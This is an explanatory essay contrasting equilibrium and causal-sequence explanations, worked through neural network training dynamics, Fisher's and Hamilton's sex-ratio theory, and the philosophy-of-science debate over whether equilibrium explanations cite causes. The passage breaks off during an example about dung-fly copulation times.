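# Equilibrium and causal-sequence explanations of what neural network training produces

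## Two ways to explain what a training run produced

An equilibrium explanation shows why a wide range of starting points would all have led to an outcome, without describing the path the process actually took. A causal-sequence explanation traces the actual events from the starting point to the outcome. Philosophers of biology worked out this distinction for evolution. Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used a well-known account of the sex ratio to argue that biologists can explain an outcome without knowing its history.

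The distinction also applies to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. People ask why training produced a particular result, such as a model that solves a problem by one method and not another, or one that gives a strange answer to an unusual question. Such questions are easier to study in networks than in most of evolution, because a developer can train the same network a hundred times from different starting points and compare the results, while nobody can rerun the history of the mammals.

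### The bowl and the valleys

A ball released anywhere inside a smooth bowl ends up at the bottom. The shape of the bowl, gravity and friction explain why. The point of release isn't part of the explanation, because any other point would have given the same result. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives a similar example of a cup of coffee in an office. The coffee is at room temperature because it has been standing in the room for hours, and we can explain this without knowing how hot it was at the start.

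A ball released over hilly ground with several valleys also comes to rest at a low point, for the same reason, but which valley it ends up in depends on where it started. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends in that outcome. The whole bowl is one basin, while hilly ground has a basin for each valley, with ridges as the borders between them.

Knowing which basin the ball started in is often enough to explain where it ended up. If it started anywhere west of the ridge, it ended in the western valley, and its exact starting point is irrelevant. So equilibrium explanations lie on a continuum, as Pendergraft describes in *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation*. At one end is the global equilibrium, which a system reaches from practically every starting point. A system reaches a local equilibrium only from a limited range of starting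 points, so the explanation has to specify that range. The narrower the range, the more the explanation has to include about the actual start, until at the far end it specifies only the actual starting conditions.

Causal-sequence explanation is the more familiar form. Pendergraft quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) gives an example from geology in which the order of events is essential to the explanation. The Hawaiian Islands lie in a line, with the biggest at the eastern end. The standard hypothesis is that the Pacific plate drifted across a hot spot in the mantle, which caused one eruption after another. The youngest island is the biggest because it has had the least time to erode, and it is in the east because of the direction in which the plate moved.

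### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes an output from these weights and an input, such as an image or a piece of text in numerical form. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the desired ones.

Gradient descent is the usual way to lower the loss. At each step the training program works out the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

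new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the picture of the hilly ground, the loss is the height and the weights are the ball's position. The ball can move in only two directions, though, while a large network has billions.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, characterize a training process by the network's architecture (how it combines inputs and weights), the data, the loss, and the learning rule, in which they include the recipe for choosing the initial weights. That recipe typically draws each weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and the program usually shuffles the data as well. A random seed is the number that fixes these random choices. A run is one complete training of a network from one starting point, and a checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through,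 from which training can resume.

The starting point is the set of weights at the beginning of the training run being explained. These weights may be drawn at random, but developers often train a finished model further on a new task, and that second run starts from the weights the first one produced.

Simon and colleagues stress how open training is to inspection. A researcher can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and so obtain the full causal sequence of any run. The raw record would explain very little, because most questions are about something coarser, such as the network's learned mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces its outputs. Simon and colleagues note that researchers who study these mechanisms have no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. How finely to describe a mechanism therefore remains partly a matter of choice.

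### Two weights and one training example

A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show both forms of explanation at work. For an input of two numbers (x₁, x₂) it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training data consist of a single example: for the input (1, 1) the output should be 2. On that input the network outputs w₁ + w₂, so a standard squared-error loss is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

The loss is zero wherever the two weights add up to 2. Those points form a straight line, so the loss landscape is a long trough with a flat floor.

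The gradients for w₁ and w₂ are both w₁ + w₂ − 2, so every step adds the same amount to both weights. Their sum moves toward 2, and their difference, w₁ − w₂, never changes.

Suppose a run with a learning rate of 0.1 starts at (0, 0). The sum of the weights is 2 too low, so the first step raises each weight by 0.2, to (0.2, 0.2), and the second moves them to (0.36, 0.36). Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the run converges to (1, 1). If the run starts at (3, 0) instead, the sum is 1 too high. The first step moves the weights to (2.9, −0.1), and the run converges to (2.5, −0.5), where the weights still differ by 3, as they did at the start.

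Both trained networks output 2 for the input (1, 1), and both fit the training data perfectly. For the input (1, −1), which was not in the training data, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 3.

The second network outputs 2 for (1, 1) because gradient descent pushes the sum of its weights toward 2, whatever the weights were at the start. This is a global equilibrium explanation. The network's output for (1, −1) is w₁ − w₂, which training didn't change. That output is 3 because the difference was 3 when training began, so the explanation has to include the starting weights. The order of events doesn't matter here, since there was only one training example. Larger networks can also show path dependence, where the final result depends on the details and order of what happened during training.

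The fixed difference is an instance of a general law. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) studied symmetries of the loss, which are changes to the weights that leave the loss unchanged. In the two-weight network, adding any amount to w₁ and subtracting it from w₂ is such a change. They proved that each symmetry in a broad class has a corresponding combination of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

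Their symmetries come from a network's architecture and hold for any data. One comes from softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, so certain sums of last-layer weights stay at their initial values and do not affect any output. The symmetry in the two-weight network instead comes from having too little training data to determine the difference. There, what remains of the starting point does affect outputs, but only on inputs unlike the training example, so checking the training loss would never reveal it.

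### Adding weight decay

Training programs commonly include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Write λ for its strength and t for training time, counted as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For small steps, the two weights now change at the rates

dw₁/dt = −(w₁ + w₂ − 2) − λw₁

dw₂/dt = −(w₁ + w₂ − 2) − λw₂

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the shared gradient. The difference then shrinks at a rate of λ times itself, so at time t it equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−λt). Adding the two lines shows that the sum settles at 4/(2 + λ) much faster, at a rate of 2 + λ.

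With λ = 0.01 the run from (3, 0) goes like this:

| Training time t | Steps at learning rate 0.1 | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.99 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 1.99 | 0.02 |

The output for (1, 1) stops a little short of 2 because weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. It has settled after 50 steps, and training would look finished to anyone watching it. The output for (1, −1) is still 2.85 at that point, and explaining that value requires knowing the starting point. After 5,000 steps it is nearly 0, as it would be from any moderate starting point, because weight decay removes any difference between the weights that the data do not maintain. The architecture and the data are the same in both cases, so whether history matters here depends on the training process and how long it lasts. Simon and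 colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the decay is vanishingly small and time is unlimited. Training then first minimizes the loss and afterward finds the solution with the smallest weights among those with that loss. Here those weights are (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, compared with 6.5 for (2.5, −0.5).

The exponential law holds outside toy examples. When Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, for 100 passes through a dataset of small photographs, the sums of last-layer weights followed the predicted e^(−λt) curves almost exactly. Other conserved quantities behave less simply. Where a network rescales its signals to a standard size, for instance, the overall length of the weights just before that point stays constant under gradient flow, but steps of finite size make it grow steadily even without weight decay.

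For language models, the relevant method is AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent with built-in weight decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), developers typically set the weight decay λ to 0.1, and AdamW averages its updates over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, that would be 10,000 steps. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) expresses this timescale as a fraction τ of the whole run and shows that the weights contain a "decaying memory of the initialization". At a constant learning rate, the initial weights enter the final ones multiplied by e^(−1/τ). If τ is 0.2, close to the value in some of the paper's own models, this factor is 0.7 percent. Those models used a learning rate that falls steadily to zero, which halves the exponent and raises the factor to about 8 percent.

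Such figures measure only what the final weights inherit directly from the initial weights. The initial weights also have an indirect influence, because they determine the first gradients, which change the weights used to compute the next gradients, and so on through the run. The simple model that Bergsma and colleagues use to analyze loss curves excludes this indirect influence by assumption, since it has a single minimum and treats the updates as random noise. The two-weight network also has a single minimum once decay is on. In a loss landscape with many valleys, the initial weights can determine which valley a run ends in, even when almost none of their direct contribution remains in the final weights.

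### The form of explanation depends on the property

Whether a training outcome has an equilibrium explanation therefore depends on which of its properties we are explaining. Without weight decay, one output of the network at (2.5, −0.5) has an equilibrium explanation, but explaining another requires the network's starting point. Similarly, erosion eventually wears down the Hawaiian islands whatever their history, but their order of size along the chain depends on the order of the eruptions.

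Often the properties differ in their level of description. "The weights add up to 2" is a coarse description of where the second run ended, and "the weights are 2.5 and −0.5" is a finer one that implies it. Runs from other starting points also end with weights that add up to 2, but the individual weights differ. Similarly, networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, share a method but differ in the details from run to run. However, two properties can differ in this way even at the same level of description. The sum and the difference of two weights are each a single number, but only the difference depends on the starting point.

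Anyone claiming that networks converge also needs to name the property that converges, because two networks can match on one measure and differ on another. The networks at (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) have the same training loss, but their outputs for (1, −1) differ by 3. Simon and colleagues report that whether large models appear to converge on the same internal representations, meaning the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside them, depends crucially on the measure of similarity.

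### What agreement between runs can show

Suppose a developer trains the two-weight network with a hundred random seeds, and every run ends with an output close to 0 for (1, −1). The agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on the seed. It does not show why, because quite different set-ups would produce the same agreement.

Weight decay over a long run can bring training to the same solution from different starting points, and so can better data. Adding a second training example, with input (1, −1) and desired output 0, changes the loss to ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁ − w₂)². This turns the trough into a bowl with its bottom at (1, 1), and runs from any starting point converge there quickly without weight decay.

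But the hundred runs might agree even if training does not push them toward the same result. Suppose the recipe for initial weights draws them from a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. The difference between the two weights then typically starts at around 0.014 in size, and training on the single original example does not change it. Every run therefore begins and ends near 0 on the untrained input, whereas a model that started at (3, 0) after earlier training would end at 3. The hundred seeds sample only the starting points that the recipe produces, which may be a small part of the range that matters.

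An equilibrium explanation therefore has to identify what makes the runs agree. According to *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, such an explanation must identify both the features that determine the equilibrium and the features that allowed the system to reach it. For the coffee, these are the room temperature and several hours of heat loss through the cup. For the two weights under decay, they are a loss with a single lowest point and a run long enough for the difference to fade. Identifying the cause also supports predictions that agreement alone does not. If decay is responsible, stopping training early will bring the disagreement back. If the second training example is responsible, removing that example will bring it back. If the runs agree only because they started close together, a wider spread of initial weights will make them disagree, and longer training will not remove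 the disagreement.

For large networks, the causes of convergence are still in question. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different initial weights, sizes and architectures learn similar internal representations, and that image generators with different architectures turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also collect candidate explanations. In some simplified models, the similarity follows from averaging over very many random components. For networks without nonlinear parts, mathematicians have proved that it arises from a built-in tendency of gradient descent on random batches of data. Other work traces it to structure in the data. If that is the cause, the similarity should persist when the architecture changes and weaken when the data change. Simon and colleagues list the range of settings in which convergence occurs as an open problem.

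## Fisher's sex ratio, an outcome explained without its history

Biologists have identified what makes populations converge on a sex ratio. Most animal species produce males and females in roughly equal numbers, and R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, explained why in three pages, without formulas, in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* traces the arithmetic behind his explanation to an 1884 work by Carl Düsing. Charles Darwin had published his own argument in 1871 but withdrew it in 1874, writing of the problem that it was "safer to leave its solution to the future".

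### Twenty males and eighty females

Suppose a population has 20 adult males and 80 adult females, who together produce 400 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 400/20 = 20 offspring and females average 400/80 = 5.

Among the mothers of these adults, one with ten sons has 200 grandchildren on average, one with ten daughters has 50, and one with the typical mix of two sons and eight daughters has 80. If the tendency to bear sons is heritable, it spreads, and the share of males in the population rises.

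The advantage shrinks as males become more common. With 40 males and 60 females, a male averages 10 offspring and a female 6.7. With 50 of each, both average 8, so ten children give their mother 80 grandchildren on average, whatever their sexes. If males outnumber females, parents who bear daughters have the advantage. The ratio therefore moves toward even from either side.

The argument doesn't depend on who mates with whom. If one male fathered all 400 young, the 20 males would still average 20 offspring. Düsing already understood this. Darwin's version needed monogamy because it relied on members of the more common sex failing to find a partner.

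Fisher's argument explains the sex ratio in the population, but not the mix of sons and daughters in each family. Once the ratio is even, selection no longer favours any particular mix. A population is at equilibrium if every mother bears five of each, but also if half the mothers bear only sons and half only daughters. Hamilton (1967) mentions fungus gnats whose broods are almost entirely of one sex, although the population has an even ratio.

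### Equal spending

Fisher's own addition was to count what parents spend on their offspring. Suppose a mother has resources T and spends a fraction p of them on sons. If a son costs c_m on average and a daughter c_f, she has pT/c_m sons and (1 − p)T/c_f daughters. Let her children's generation contain m males and f females, who together produce N young. Her expected number of grandchildren is then

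(N/m) × pT/c_m + (N/f) × (1 − p)T/c_f

A mother who spends a different fraction, p*, has more grandchildren than this by

T × (p* − p) × (N/(m c_m) − N/(f c_f))

The last bracket is the number of grandchildren per unit spent on sons minus the number per unit spent on daughters. Mothers gain by spending more on sons when it is positive and less when it is negative. It is zero when the population spends the same total on each sex, m c_m = f c_f, so the equilibrium ratio of males to females is c_f/c_m.

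If a son takes twice the resources to raise as a daughter, for example, the equilibrium has one male for every two females. In a population of 100 males and 200 females with 1,200 young, a male averages 12 offspring and a female 6. A mother with the resources for twelve daughters could instead raise six sons, and she would have 72 grandchildren either way. If the 1,200 young came from 150 males and 150 females, both sexes would average 8 offspring. Six sons would then give her 48 grandchildren and twelve daughters 96, so selection would favour daughters.

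This version also explains why slightly more boys than girls are born. Boys die more often than girls before they are independent, and parents spend less on a child who dies early, so they spend less on the average son than on the average daughter. As the textbook chapter *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* points out, equal total spending on each sex then requires more boys than girls at birth. John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, had found more boys than girls in each of 82 years of London christening records, and in 1710 he attributed the pattern to divine providence.

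### What the argument does without

We can observe that a species has an even sex ratio today without knowing what the ratio was ten thousand generations ago. If males were scarce then, selection favoured parents who bore sons, and if females were scarce, it favoured parents who bore daughters. The ratio may also have swung back and forth. Fisher's argument covers all of these histories, so it explains the present ratio without settling which one occurred.

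In his 1983 paper, Sober defined equilibrium explanations by this feature. In a passage that Pendergraft quotes, he wrote that such an explanation can succeed "in the face of considerable ignorance of the actual forces and initial conditions". He concluded that we can sometimes explain an event without naming its cause, but other philosophers dispute this.

Fisher's explanation still needs some facts about the past. *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* treats his model as an if/then law, comparable to Newton's law of gravitation. An even ratio must evolve in any population if mating is random and parents differ heritably in their mix of sons and daughters. To explain the ratio in a particular species, a biologist has to add that the species met these conditions for long enough, which is a claim about history, though a much less detailed one than a record of past ratios.

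Hamilton tested how far a population could be pushed from equilibrium and still return. His computer model had three genetic types of female, which bore only sons, equal numbers of each sex, or only daughters. In one run he removed every female of the mixed type. In another he removed every female that bore only sons and nearly all of the mixed type, so that 999 of every 1,000 remaining females bore only daughters. Both populations returned to an even ratio. But selection can produce an even ratio only if the types in the population span it. It could not do so if every type bore between 10 and 30 percent sons.

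### Two traits and their fitness lines

Sober's 1983 paper also contains a more general model, which Pendergraft reproduces. Some members of a population have trait A and the others have trait B. A graph plots each trait's fitness, meaning its average number of offspring, against the share of the population that has A. The line for A slopes downward and the line for B slopes upward, so each trait does better when it is rare. The lines cross at a point E, where both traits are equally fit and their shares stop changing.

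To put numbers on this, let p be the share of A, and suppose that the average A individual has 1.5 − p offspring and the average B individual 0.5 + p. The lines then cross at p = 0.5. If A starts at 10 percent, A individuals average 1.4 offspring and B individuals 0.6. Assuming that offspring have their parent's trait, the share of A in the next generation is

(0.1 × 1.4) / (0.1 × 1.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.21

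Now exchange the two lines, so that each trait does better when it is common. Repeating the calculation for 15 generations gives these shares of A:

| Generation | Rare trait favoured, start at 10% | Rare trait favoured, start at 90% | Common trait favoured, start at 49% | Common trait favoured, start at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
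| 10 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 10.6% | 89.4% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Populations that start 80 percentage points apart end in the same place when selection favours the rare trait, while populations that start 2 points apart end at opposite extremes when it favours the common trait. E is an equilibrium in both cases, since a population at exactly 50 percent would stay there, but it is stable only when selection favours the rare trait. With the lines exchanged, a small deviation from E grows by about half in each generation.

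The end states, 0 and 100 percent, are absorbing, which means a population can enter them but cannot leave. The model excludes mutation, so once the last A individual has died, no parent can produce another. With the original lines, every starting point except these two states leads to E. With the lines exchanged, every population ends up in one of the two states unless it starts exactly at E.

### From global to local equilibria

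With the original lines, E is a global equilibrium. We can explain why A and B are equally common by saying only that both traits were present at the start. With the lines exchanged, a population of only A is a local equilibrium. To explain it, we also have to say that A started above 50 percent, which rules out half the possible starting points. The continuum between global and local equilibria comes from Sober's 1983 paper and is the direct source of the question whether many or few starting points lead to an outcome.

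How precisely we need to know where the population started also depends on how close that was to the border between basins. Suppose we know from records only that A began at "roughly half". With the original lines, that is more than enough to explain the present population. With the lines exchanged, we can't even tell from it which trait should have won. A record of "roughly 90 percent" would be just as vague, but it would explain the outcome, because every starting value near 90 percent leads to a population of only A.

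### When siblings mate

Fisher's equilibrium is global only among populations that meet his assumptions, and Hamilton examined several that do not.

Fisher's argument counts grandchildren, so it assumes that a gene affecting the sex ratio passes on through both sons and daughters. A gene on the Y chromosome passes only from father to son. Hamilton calculated what would happen if a mutation made sperm carrying the Y chromosome always fertilize the egg, so that males with the mutation fathered only sons. Starting with one such male in 1,000, and assuming two offspring per female, the expected number of females fell below one by the 15th generation. The mutation kept spreading as females became scarcer, and the population died out.

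The assumption that fails more widely is random mating across the whole population. Hamilton considered small parasitic insects that lay their eggs in a host, such as the larva of another insect. In his model, exactly n fertilized females settle on each host. Their offspring mate only with one another, and the fertilized daughters then leave to find new hosts. He derived a sex ratio, measured as the fraction of males, that he called "unbeatable":

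(n − 1) / 2n

The formula gives 1/4 for two females per host, 1/3 for three, and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches Fisher's 1/2 as n grows. For a single female it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

A case with two females, each laying 20 eggs, shows where the bias comes from. Count a female's success as the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilize. If both females have 10 sons and 10 daughters, each scores 20. If one changes to 5 sons and 15 daughters, the group has 15 males and 25 females. Her sons, a third of the males, fertilize a third of the females, which makes 8.3, and with her 15 daughters she scores 23.3. The same calculation gives her scores for other choices:

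| Her sons and daughters | Score if the other female has 10 and 10 | Score if the other female has 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| 5 and 15 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| 1 and 19 | 21.6 | 24.7 |

Five sons is the best of these choices in both columns. Sons beyond the fifth mostly take matings from their brothers, and each one replaces a daughter whom those brothers could have fertilized.

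Hamilton's formula is an approximation because it does not track genes. He also ran a full genetic simulation for two females per host, in which males developed from unfertilized eggs, as they do in wasps. When the available types had 21, 22 and 23 percent sons, the 21 percent type took over from any starting mix. Further runs placed the unbeatable ratio between 0.205 and 0.215, somewhat below the formula's 0.25, and Hamilton could not explain the gap. Taylor and Bulmer later derived the equilibrium separately for this kind of inheritance and for the ordinary kind in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (1980).

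Another of his simulations, again with two females per host, produced a local equilibrium. Its types had 30, 20 and 10 percent sons. The population had a stable sex ratio of 0.267, at which the gene for more sons had a frequency of 83.5 percent, but it also had an unstable equilibrium at some frequency between 88.8 and 99.9 percent. A population that starts just below that frequency returns to 0.267, but if it starts above, the gene takes over completely and the ratio settles at 0.3. To explain a ratio of 0.267 in such a population, we would have to add that the gene was not nearly universal at the start.

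Neither Fisher's sex ratio of 1/2 nor Hamilton's of 1/4 depends on what the ratio used to be. Fisher's explanation assumes mating across the whole population, while Hamilton's assumes mating within small groups. If these explanations are right, species with different mating structures should have different sex ratios, whatever their histories. Sober argues that the fair test compares otherwise similar populations, because a mating structure makes a ratio more likely without guaranteeing it.

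Bark beetles come close to such a comparison. Hamilton cites counts for two species from the same tribe. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, 21 of 196 beetles were male, a shortage typical of beetles that mate with their siblings. In *Carposinus perakensis*, whose young adults leave the nest and pair off elsewhere, 26 of 58 were male. In a third group of bark beetles, each male mates with several females, but only after the beetles have dispersed. Their sex ratio is about even, which suggests that the shortage of males comes from mating within the family and not from polygamy.

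Some wasps change their sex ratio with the circumstances, so ratios can be compared within a single species. In an experiment that Hamilton describes, females of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* laid about 20 percent male eggs under control conditions. When other wasps were present and the host already carried eggs, that share rose to 59 percent. Hamilton's theory predicts an increase, but his simple formulas give at most 25 percent for two females on a host. Szala and Shackelford (2019) report similar adjustments in later studies. Fig wasps vary their sex ratio with the amount of inbreeding and the competition for mates. Among parasitic wasps, the first female to use a host lays mostly daughters, while the second adjusts her ratio to the competition her sons will face.

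## Whether an equilibrium explanation names causes

In the model with two traits, a population ends with A and B equally common whether it starts with 10 percent A or 90 percent. Sober claims that an equilibrium explanation can succeed without naming a cause. A good way to tell apart the many replies to this claim is to ask whether starting with 10 percent A is a cause of that population's even split.

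### Why explanations seem to need causes

The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of its shadow. We can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. As Valeriano Iranzo recounts in an introduction for the journal teorema (2019), this was one of the best-known objections to Carl Hempel's account, on which explaining an event meant deriving it from laws and initial conditions. By the 1990s most philosophers of science favoured accounts that require causes. In one of the most influential, Wesley Salmon held that we explain an event by identifying the causal processes that produced it and the interactions between them.

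Lewis set a weaker requirement in *Causal Explanation*. An explanation has to give only some information about an event's causal history, because nobody could recount all of it. A car crash might be caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner, and each of these has causes of its own. The information can be abstract, for instance that some biological process was at work. It can also be negative. If a CIA agent happened to be in the room when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" is an explanation because it rules out a plot.

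Pendergraft combines the two into a strict requirement that an explanation specify some of the causal processes in the event's actual history. People who accept this requirement often also hold that an explanation gets better the more causal information it contains.

### Sober's objection

Fisher's argument fails the strict requirement because it doesn't identify which history occurred. Pendergraft quotes Sober's point that "disjunctions of causal scenarios will sometimes fail to say what the cause is". Skow gives a simple example of such a disjunction in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*. A window breaks, and only Huey, Dewey and Louie were near enough to throw a rock at it. Someone who knows that Dewey didn't throw a rock, and that either Huey or Louie did, still doesn't know who broke the window.

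Skow nevertheless counts this knowledge as a partial causal explanation, because it shortens the list of possible causes. Lewis's standard also admits it, although he lists being "unduly disjunctive" as a defect in an explanation. Sober thinks such a liberal standard lets in almost anything. If a 10-meter flagpole casts a 15-meter shadow at nine in the morning, for example, we learn from the shadow that whatever caused the pole's height produced a pole able to cast that shadow. Skow replies that this fact excludes none of the possible causes. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* defends some of the supposed counterexamples against Skow, arguing that his theory is still too permissive.

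Fisher's explanation is causal by the liberal standard, because it excludes every history in which selection had no effect on the sex ratio. But the standard is very easy to meet. Lewis finds some information in a doctor's remark that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The remark excludes the possibility that opium is inert and its sellers secretly give each patient a real sedative. Biologists value Fisher's argument for much more than the histories it excludes, so anyone who reads it as causal has to find more in it than that.

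### Information about forces

Pendergraft looks for an equilibrium explanation's causal information in the forces. Sober's continuum from global to local equilibria combines ignorance of the starting point with ignorance of the forces. Pendergraft separates them and adds a second continuum for how much information an explanation gives about the causal forces.

In the two-trait model, an explanation can leave out the starting share almost entirely but needs the fitness lines, which show that each trait does better when it is rare. Without them we could say only that from some range of starting points the population somehow reaches an even split. Pendergraft considers that trivial, like explaining the state of a gas by saying that its molecules collide and somehow produce it. He therefore replaces the strict requirement with a weaker one, that an explanation must provide information about the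 causal factors that influenced whether the event occurred. The fitness lines meet this requirement. An explanation may therefore omit the start at 10 percent, though this doesn't settle whether that start was a cause.

The reply depends on treating selection as a force that acts on a population, which Pendergraft notes is contentious. If selection is only a statistical summary of many births and deaths, the fitness lines summarize the effects of causes without naming any. Still, Skow wrote in the same paper that philosophers now widely reject the claim that equilibrium explanations are non-causal, and Pendergraft reports that Sober acknowledged in correspondence that he had pointed the way to a causal reading.

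### What an intervention would change

James Woodward's account of causation, which Pendergraft and many others draw on, offers a test that doesn't depend on the word "force". Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, state it for single events. An explanation cites the values of a cause and an effect, and a true general claim that setting the cause to some other value would have changed the effect. The change to the cause must be an intervention, which acts directly on the cause and leaves the rest of the causal structure as it was. Pressing the gas pedal explains why a car accelerated because the car would not have accelerated if the pedal had been left alone.

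If we change the starting share of A from 10 percent to 3 or 90, the population still ends evenly split, but if we set it to zero, only B remains. The test requires just one alternative value that would change the outcome, so the starting share passes, though only because A has to be present at all. In the two-weight network with weight decay, no choice of starting weights changes where a long enough run ends up, so the starting weights aren't a cause of the final output unless we stop the run early.

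The features that create the equilibrium pass the test. If the average B individual had 0.7 + p offspring instead of 0.5 + p, where p is the share of A, the lines would cross where 1.5 − p = 0.7 + p, and the population would settle at 40 percent A from any mixed start. Woodward himself regards Sober's example as a causal explanation.

Angela Potochnik builds on this in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*. If the office were warmer, the coffee standing in it would end up warmer, however hot it was at first. She cites Jaakko Kuorikoski's point that this dependence holds between the properties of a system and its equilibrium, not between an earlier event and a later one. She calls such explanations "broadly causal". In her view, they have the advantage of indicating how widely the dependence holds, which a record of the process may not do. Someone could describe without error how eight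 ounces of coffee at 170 degrees Fahrenheit lost heat by evaporation, conduction, convection and radiation until it reached 70 degrees, and a reader still might not learn that a cup of cold tea would have ended at 70 degrees too.

A stable system's resistance to manipulation rules out at most the starting point as a cause, and only when the equilibrium is global. If the fitness lines are swapped, moving the start from 49 to 51 percent reverses the outcome. The starting point is then a cause by anyone's standard, and an equilibrium explanation has to mention it, if only as a range. Giving this range makes the explanation more reliable without making it broader.

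Blanchard and colleagues define breadth as holding in more circumstances. They distinguish it from guidance, which means stating the circumstances a causal claim needs in order to hold. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is less reliable than the same claim about low-density cholesterol, because only that kind does the damage. Adding "A began above 50 percent" improves an explanation in the same way.

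### Leaving out what makes no difference

Michael Strevens thinks that leaving out the starting point is part of what makes an explanation good. In his procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, we begin with all the physical influences on an event and a set of premises from which the event follows by way of those influences. We then delete every premise the derivation doesn't need and weaken the rest as far as we can while the event still follows. If the event is a window shattering, this removes the details that affect only how it shatters, not whether it does.

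We can weaken the premise that A started at 10 percent to "between 5 and 15 percent", and the even split still follows. We can weaken it much further, since A would reach 46 percent by generation 15 even from a share of one in a million. The procedure ends with the premise that both traits were present. In *Depth*, Strevens (2011) concludes that a causal explanation should not specify the path when the path makes no difference to the end state.

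Strevens also answers the worry about disjunctions, by requiring the alternatives to be neighbours in the underlying physics. This excludes "a rock or a sonic boom", which is a poor explanation of a broken window even though either would break it. The points from which a ball could roll down into a basin are neighbours in this sense, and an explanation that covers all of them still describes the ball's actual descent, only very abstractly. The possible starting shares of A also form a continuous range, which makes them more like the ball's starting points than like the rock and the boom.

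Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, holds that the exact sex ratio in the year 1000 is "too specific" to be a cause of today's ratio. On his view, the cause is that the ratio was never extreme, meaning that the population was never all one sex. Fisher's argument then shows why this cause leads to an even ratio.

Skow compares this to striking a match. The match lit because someone struck it, and the oxygen in the room is a reason why striking it had that effect. A reason of this second kind need not be a cause of the event. When Jill throws a rock at a window and Joan catches it, Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact. Jill's throw is the reason the catch mattered, but nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw a rock at it. Skow argues that Fisher's argument can likewise be an excellent response to "why is the ratio even?" even though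 it doesn't give the causes of the even ratio. This view keeps the thesis that only causes explain events, but it departs somewhat from common usage. "The ratio was never extreme" is an unsatisfying answer on its own, and Skow accepts that nobody would believe it without Fisher's argument.

Whether the exact start is a cause also depends on how finely we describe the outcome. After 15 generations, the population that began at 10 percent A has 49.998 percent A, and the one that began at 90 percent has 50.002 percent. We need the exact start to explain why the share is 49.998 percent, by both Woodward's test and Strevens's, but not to explain why the traits are about equally common.

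The exact start can still arguably be called a cause. Suppose a fox eats a rabbit in a wood so full of foxes that another would soon have caught it. This fox made little difference to the rabbit's prospects, but it did kill the rabbit. Likewise, the population's actual history began at 10 percent, whatever would have happened otherwise. Anyone who, like Salmon, thinks of causes as parts of the process that produced an event can count the start as one. Lewis's own theory of causation allows for chains, in which one event depends on another that depends on a third. The exact share in each generation depends on the share in the one before, back to the start. But if the outcome is only that the traits are about equally common, the chain does not reach it, because generation 15 would still have been about even if generation 14 had stood at 49 percent.

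So philosophers can disagree about whether the start is a cause and agree that an explanation of the even split doesn't need it.

### Models that misrepresent the causes

Collin Rice thinks the causal replies concede too little. Biologists use optimality models to work out the best available strategy under given constraints, and Rice (2013) argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* that many of these models explain a trait without accurately representing any of its causes.

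One of his examples is G. A. Parker's study of dung flies. Females mate with several males, and the last of two males fertilizes about 80 percent of the eggs, so a male guards the female after mating. Searching and guarding take 156 minutes on average. Longer copulation fertilizes more eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays the search for the next female. If a male copulates for c minutes and fertilizes a share f(c) of the eggs, the best c is the one that maximizes

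f(c) / (156 + c)

With the curve that Parker measured, the best time was 41 minutes. The observed average was 36.

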